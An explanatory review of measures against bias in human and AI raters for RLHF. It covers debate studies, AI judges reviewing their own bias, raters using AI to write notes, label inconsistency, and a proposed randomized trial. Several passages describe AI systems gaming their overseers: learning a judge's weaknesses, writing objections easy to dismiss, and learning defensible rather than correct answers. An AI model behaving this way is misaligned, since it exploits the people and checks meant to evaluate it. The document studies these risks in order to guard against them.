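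Neither experiment shows whether debate helps because each side points out the other's mistakes or just because the judge sees both cases. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these explanations by showing a judge one adviser, two advisers who had not seen each other's arguments, or a debate. The advisers and debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small model even in 2024. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo rather than a person, and the researchers had trained it further on human judgments from earlier debate studies.

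| | One adviser | Two separate advisers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judged by people | 78% | not tested | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, judged by people | 60% | not tested | 70% |
| Stories, judged by an AI system | 68% | 75% | 77% |

Seeing a separate case for each answer gave judges 7 of the 9 points they gained from debate. Judges were also as accurate with single-round debates, which have no replies, as with longer ones. If the same is true of people, a programme could get most of the benefit by showing raters a case for each answer, which is much simpler than running a debate.

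But the figures don't show that showing raters both sides would improve on current practice. A rater normally sees an answer that the system chose, and a good system usually chooses the right one. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with a debate or similar method than with the answer a modern frontier model chose. In their Study 1, where the system chose the answer, reading the arguments for both sides had no clear overall benefit.

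The study of COVID-19 claims suggests why. Debate helped mainly by making people less likely to abandon a right answer. Among people who started out very confident and right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after hearing one adviser, and the difference was larger among the less confident. People who started out wrong were about as likely to correct themselves either way. Debate seems to have protected people from an adviser who was wrong half the time. A rater gains less from that protection when the system is wrong only one time in ten.

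### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. A 2022 review by Bertrand and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite, lists delaying the system's prediction among the suggested remedies for confirmation bias. A rater who has already worked out her own answer can compare it with the system's and may notice if the two disagree.

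Everyone in both of the 2025 studies by Recchia and colleagues, and everyone who judged the COVID-19 claims, gave an estimate before seeing any advice. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell how much difference estimating first made. It did not reliably protect people from bad advice, though. When Rahman and colleagues' single adviser contradicted people, 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong answer, and 75% of those who had been wrong switched to the right one. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent.

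People found it harder to recognise the adviser's wrong answers when they had already chosen the same ones. In those cases, 81% kept their answer, compared with 90% when both were right. A programme that looks only at disagreements between its raters and the system would miss the errors they share.

Deciding first also requires some knowledge of the subject. In Study 1 the first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so most participants had no real opinion to compare with the system's. An independent first answer could be valuable from a rater who understands the subject, but from one who doesn't it is mostly a guess. Deciding first might even do harm if she expects to defend that guess, since people in Tetlock's 1989 experiment thought less critically after they had stated a position to an audience.

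### Who should write the opposing case

The rater can write the case against an answer herself, or the system can write it for her. The system's help would matter most to someone like the rater who knew nothing about password hashing. It could point out that MD5 is too fast for hashing passwords, and she could then look that up.

If the system never learned the fact that would refute its answer, neither of the two cases it writes will mention that fact. The system can also invent support for either side. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people judged wrongly and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater defending the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. They expect useful debates to depend on evidence that the judge can verify, because a debater could otherwise make up a different story in which its answer was true.

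Having the system argue both sides can also make a one-sided question look balanced. Suppose an answer is right 95% of the time and the rater reads two fluent arguments of equal length, one on each side. She may treat the question as open and ignore what she knew about the system. Recchia and colleagues told participants that at least one of the two arguments had to contain a mistake, and that a flaw in one did not prove the other right. Raters would probably also need to know how often the system's first choice is correct.

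If a system is rewarded when raters approve its answer, and it also writes the objections they read, training will favour objections that are easy to dismiss. Developers can remove this incentive by having a second copy of the system write the objections and rewarding that copy only when the rater rejects the answer. But the second copy then has an incentive to attack good answers, so the first copy has to be able to reply. This is the reasoning behind debate.

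Competition seems to change what training produces. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, the debaters quoted about twice as many words from the story, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. When they trained lone advisers to persuade the same judge, the advisers quoted 70% less (a barely significant change) and accuracy didn't improve. The advisers' success with that judge also carried over poorly to a different AI judge, which suggests they had learned the first judge's particular weaknesses. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, selecting more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while selecting more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate.

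These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but the judges were AI systems and the training was light compared with what developers do now. The detective-story debates also showed that a manipulative style can win human votes for either side, so competition doesn't guarantee that the better-supported side wins.

### AI judges that review their own bias

Developers increasingly use AI systems instead of people to judge answers, and these judges have biases too. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two remedies that resemble those in psychology. One warns the judge about a particular bias before it compares two answers. The other asks the judge to check its choice for that bias and decide again. The paper covers three recent models, Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B.

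In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, the judge did better after reviewing its own choice. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's tendency to be swayed by the order of the answers. The weakest judge, Gemma, improved the most. Its accuracy on pairs designed to exploit a preference for long answers rose from 76% to 92%.

A warning worked better than a review against fake authority, such as invented studies by professors at famous universities. Claude judged correctly 79% of the time with ordinary instructions, 84% after reviewing its choice and 91% after a warning. The review corrected 28 of its 106 original errors, while the warning corrected 62. In a typical failed review, Claude recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its choice had not been biased.

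These gains could come from distrust of a feature rather than from getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To build the test, the researchers had another model add fake citations to only the wrong answers. A judge that always rejected the answer with citations would have scored 100%, so a warning about citations nearly reveals which answer is wrong. Their tests on confident wording and neat formatting have the same problem, because the wrong answer always had the feature in question. Real right answers often cite sources too.

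Another of their results is consistent with this. When Claude was asked in the review about "any systematic bias" rather than a specific one, the gain on fake authority shrank from 5.6 points to 2.0, and the gain on long answers shrank from 4.6 to 0.8. The general question worked as well as the specific one on order effects and emotional tone. Giving the judge a list of all seven biases kept most of the benefit, and this is more useful in practice than naming one, since nobody knows beforehand which bias will matter.

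This may not apply to human raters, although the AI judges learned from human writing and share some human biases. Yin and colleagues think that the models have already learned about these biases but don't use that knowledge unless something prompts them to. Some human errors are probably like this, but in earlier experiments warning people about anchoring didn't help, and urging them to be fair helped less than having them consider the opposite. An AI judge also follows the instruction to review every choice, without getting tired or worrying about looking inconsistent, as a human rater might.

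Rahman and colleagues compared AI and human judges more directly by giving GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge and asking it to judge as that person would. After a debate, these imitations were right about 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the people. The imitations agreed with the people they imitated on 66% of the debates. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, so the imitations captured little of what made each person go wrong. A remedy that corrects an AI judge's errors may therefore not correct a rater's, and a trial on raters would need pairs in which the answer with the citations is sometimes the better one.

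## Running these measures in a rating programme and testing them

A programme that pays raters for their time gets fewer labels for the same money if each label needs a note, a review or an objection. The extra time may also be wasted, because raters can meet each requirement without thinking any harder.

### Fewer labels for the same money

One of the cheapest measures is to ask raters to copy out the passage that supports their judgment. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) gives the full results of an experiment that McDonnell's team first reported in 2016. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Single workers agreed with the official verdict 65% of the time when they gave no passage and 80% when they gave one. The researchers did not use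 the passages in scoring. When a second worker reviewed the judgment and its passage, agreement rose to 85%, about the same as a majority vote of five workers who gave no passage (84%).

Workers who had done at least 20 of these tasks took 29 seconds when asked for a passage and 27 when not, so a fixed budget would buy only 7% fewer labels. But Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks, and careless workers may have avoided the version that asked for a passage.

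Other studies found larger increases in time or money. In a 2007 study that Kutlu and colleagues describe, marking the words that supported a label doubled the time per item. In another, from 2016, workers explained their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an opposing argument. This generally made them more accurate, but spending the same money on extra labels worked better. *ER-Test* (2022) paid workers 25 cents for a label and 35 cents for a label with an explanation, so the same budget would buy 29% fewer labels if each came with an explanation. Agreement between workers was slightly lower with explanations (0.70 against 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

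Comparing two AI answers takes longer than judging a web page, so writing a short note increases the time per judgement by a smaller proportion. If a comparison takes three minutes and a note takes one, the programme collects a quarter fewer labels for the same rater time, and the random error in its estimates grows by about 15%. The note is still worthwhile if it removes part of an error that raters share, because collecting more labels doesn't reduce that kind of error.

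Raters' notes may also be useful in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained reward models that write a critique before choosing between answers, and rewarded them partly for matching critiques written by people. On new examples, these models did better than models rewarded only for the right choice. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) builds a reward from raters' preferences and their written descriptions of what private information an answer leaked. Both uses depend on raters writing the notes themselves.

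### When an AI system writes the notes

Many online workers already use AI systems for writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so when summarising a research abstract. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and estimated that about a third of workers used them.

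These figures come from 2023 and concern summaries, which are more tedious to write than a two-sentence reason. More recent evidence is less direct. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. This doesn't show how many workers used AI, but the paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using it for open-ended questions.

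A rater who must give written reasons can vote and then have an AI system justify the vote, which produces a good note without any reflection. Worse, the requirement may lead her to paste in both answers and ask which is better, so that the AI system chooses the vote as well. If a third of raters did this, and the AI system leaned 15 percentage points further than they do towards longer answers, the formula from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk gives a shift of 5 points in the labels.

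Supervisors may not notice when raters use AI to write their notes, because AI-written text can look like good work. In the Prolific study, summaries that a detector classed as AI-written kept more of the abstract's essential keywords than the others (40% against 31%), but they were also more alike. A supervisor who grades notes on quality could therefore reward raters who used AI to write them.

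Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, only cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. The researchers caught 31 workers through near-certain signs, such as text pasted from the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of them admitted using AI. Blocking copy and paste would also stop raters from pasting in the sentence that decided their vote. A programme could have them highlight the sentence on the page instead, which would leave little for an AI system to write.

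### Guidelines and reviewers with the same blind spot

A programme that reviews notes has to explain what a good note looks like. If its guidelines use "more complete" and "better structured" as examples, raters will learn to describe their votes in those terms. The rater who preferred the ibuprofen answer for its headings could write "better structured" and pass. Fewer notes would then fail review, even if no votes had changed.

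Programmes also differ in how they choose raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues selected raters partly for agreement with the developers, while Anthropic chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the system. Selecting for agreement makes it more likely that raters and reviewers will share a mistake.

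Review also can't correct an error that never reaches a reviewer. *OSReward* (2026) describes a careful programme for judging AI systems that operate computers. Three annotators independently judged each attempt and had to write down their reasoning, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. Labelling, review and a second check of a hard set took about 800 hours. Suppose that a shared bias leads 70% of raters to choose the same wrong answer to some question. Three raters picked at random will all choose it about 34% of the time (0.7³), and a programme that reviews only disagreements will accept the label. Sending reviewers a random sample of unanimous votes would catch some of these errors if the reviewers don't share the bias.

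Outsiders can rarely judge how reliable RLHF labels are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers report no statistics on agreement between raters in their methods sections.

### Labels that may not record a preference

All of this assumes that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and give different answers when asked again. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

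PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out its inconsistent raters shifted the average rating by 13.2 points and reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests.

The appendix supports a smaller effect. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half or from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). Together that is 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may be the sum of the two, though only the first describes removing inconsistent raters. The 13.2-point figure is the gap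 between the two halves, so removing one half would move the average by only about half as much.

Some verdicts would change whichever raters were removed, and the simulation had no panels drawn from a random half of the raters for comparison. Verdicts were also unusually easy to change because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests for the dataset (*PluriHarms*, 2026). The raters judged requests, whereas RLHF raters usually compare answers.

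The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary in general. Someone who gave 95 to every request that mentioned children, including a question about car seats, would count as perfectly consistent. Someone who gave the car seat question 5 and a request for advice on grooming a child 100 would look inconsistent. The more consistent raters were also stricter, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a sign that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. The result could equally arise because people who rate whole themes as harmful score as more consistent on this measure.

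A separate count by Ghafouri and colleagues has a similar problem. They report that people's ratings of two similar requests differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, but by the appendix's classification, people correctly rated the more harmful request as more harmful in about 106 of these.

Ghafouri and colleagues' best evidence comes from three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. They acknowledge that how much this inconsistency distorts the labels used in training is an open question.

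### More consistent, or consistently wrong

Accountability should reduce inconsistency that comes from carelessness. One PRISM rater gave scores of 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. A rater who expected to be questioned about the scores would probably have read the reply properly both times.

A rater who has no real preference between two greetings but has to defend her scores may adopt a rule, such as preferring the one with an exclamation mark, and apply it every time. Her labels would become consistent without becoming more meaningful. It would be better to let her answer "no real difference". Surveys that offer "I don't know" get very different answers from those that don't.

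Considering the opposite might work best against raters' sensitivity to wording. Asking a rater whether she would have given the reactor request the same score if it had been worded more plainly is close to the instruction that worked for Lord and colleagues in 1984.

Whether consistency improves accuracy probably depends on whether raters can check the answer. In the web-page experiment, workers had the evidence in front of them, and requiring them to supply a passage raised both their agreement (from 0.61 to 0.79) and their accuracy. Simonson's students also became more predictable when held accountable, but their choices shifted towards whichever product had a decoy. Raters seem likely to become more consistent without becoming more accurate when the easiest answer to defend isn't the best one.

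Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating rating more like a survey. A programme would repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, which would cost about $250 on a $5,000 project. It could also reword some items to see whether the ratings change. These checks are cheap and worth having. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them, so a programme also needs items with known answers.

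### A trial of the three measures

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning raters to four groups after recruiting them, so that nobody could choose the easier task. The control group would vote as usual. The second group would highlight the decisive sentence and write a reason before each vote, knowing that nobody would read it, which would separate the effect of writing from that of accountability. The third would be told from the start that an expert might question them about any vote, but not what the expert's views were. The fourth would use a prompt like the one in the section on considering the opposite.

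The trial would then have three stages:

1. All four groups accept or reject the same answers from one AI system, half of them wrong. This gives each group's false positive rate before retraining.
2. Each group compares pairs of answers for the same number of paid hours, so a slow measure yields fewer labels. Developers use each group's choices to train a reward model and then a separate copy of the system.
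3. Each group judges new answers from its own copy. Some control raters also judge answers from every copy, for comparison.

The questions need answers that experts have settled, and none of the questions should appear in the training. Some should involve mistakes that raters can check, such as a wrong drug interaction. Others should have a right answer, such as "nobody knows", that is hard to defend in a short note. Raters should see the questions in random order, because their judgment may change as they tire. After paying the raters, the researchers should also ask them anonymously whether they used AI.

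### How many raters

Suppose that control raters accept 40% of wrong answers after retraining and that a measure cuts this to 35%. The 40% is close to the rates Wen and colleagues measured on questions before training. The table shows how many judgments of wrong answers each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each row adds a complication to the one above.

| Assumption | Judgments per group |
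|---|---|
| Every judgment is independent, and there is one comparison | 1,470 |
| Three measures are each compared with the control group | 1,960 |
| Each rater judges 40 wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.05 between her judgments | 5,780 |

The last row works out to about 145 raters per group, or 580 in all. The correlation is a guess, and a pilot study should measure it. If each rater judged only 20 wrong answers, the trial would need about 190 raters per group but a third fewer judgments.

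The test must include right answers as well as wrong ones, or raters could score perfectly by rejecting everything. If each rater judged 40 right and 40 wrong answers at three minutes per answer, one round of testing would take 2,320 hours. Two rounds would take nearly six times as long as the whole *OSReward* labelling effort, before anyone had labelled any training data.

More raters can't make up for training only one system per group. Two copies trained on the same labels will differ by chance. If their false positive rates typically vary by 3 points (one standard deviation), two identical procedures would appear to differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. Training five copies per group would bring this below 1%. The variation between copies would still make a real 5-point difference harder to detect than the table implies, so the final sample should be larger.

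### What would count for or against each measure

The main comparison is between each measure's group and the control group after retraining. A measure would pass if its raters accepted wrong answers at a rate at least 5 percentage points lower than the control group's and also judged more answers correctly overall. The second condition matters because raters could accept fewer wrong answers just by becoming stricter. If a measure helped before retraining but not afterwards, the system has probably learned other ways to win approval.

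If each group's result has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, a difference near zero between the groups would be good evidence against a 5-point benefit.

The clearest evidence that written reasons work would be a lower false positive rate despite fewer training labels. If the notes were fluent but raters accepted just as many wrong answers, the programme would be paying for notes that did not reduce this error. A benefit only among raters who wrote their own notes would be encouraging but weaker evidence, because those raters may have been more careful to begin with.

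Review by an unknown expert should be judged mainly on questions whose right answers are hard to defend. If reviewed raters do better at catching checkable mistakes and no worse on the hard-to-defend questions, the measure is working as Lerner and Tetlock's conditions predict. If they reject more of the honest "nobody knows" answers, and the retrained system gives fewer of them, accountability has taught the system to give defensible answers instead of right ones. Improvement on the checkable questions could hide this in the overall average, so the researchers should decide before the trial to report the two sets separately.

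Considering the opposite should make raters switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Recording their first choice as well as their vote would show directly whether it does. A worrying result would be higher accuracy on subjects that raters know and lower accuracy on subjects they don't, as in the password example. A programme could then still use the prompt, but only for raters who know the subject.
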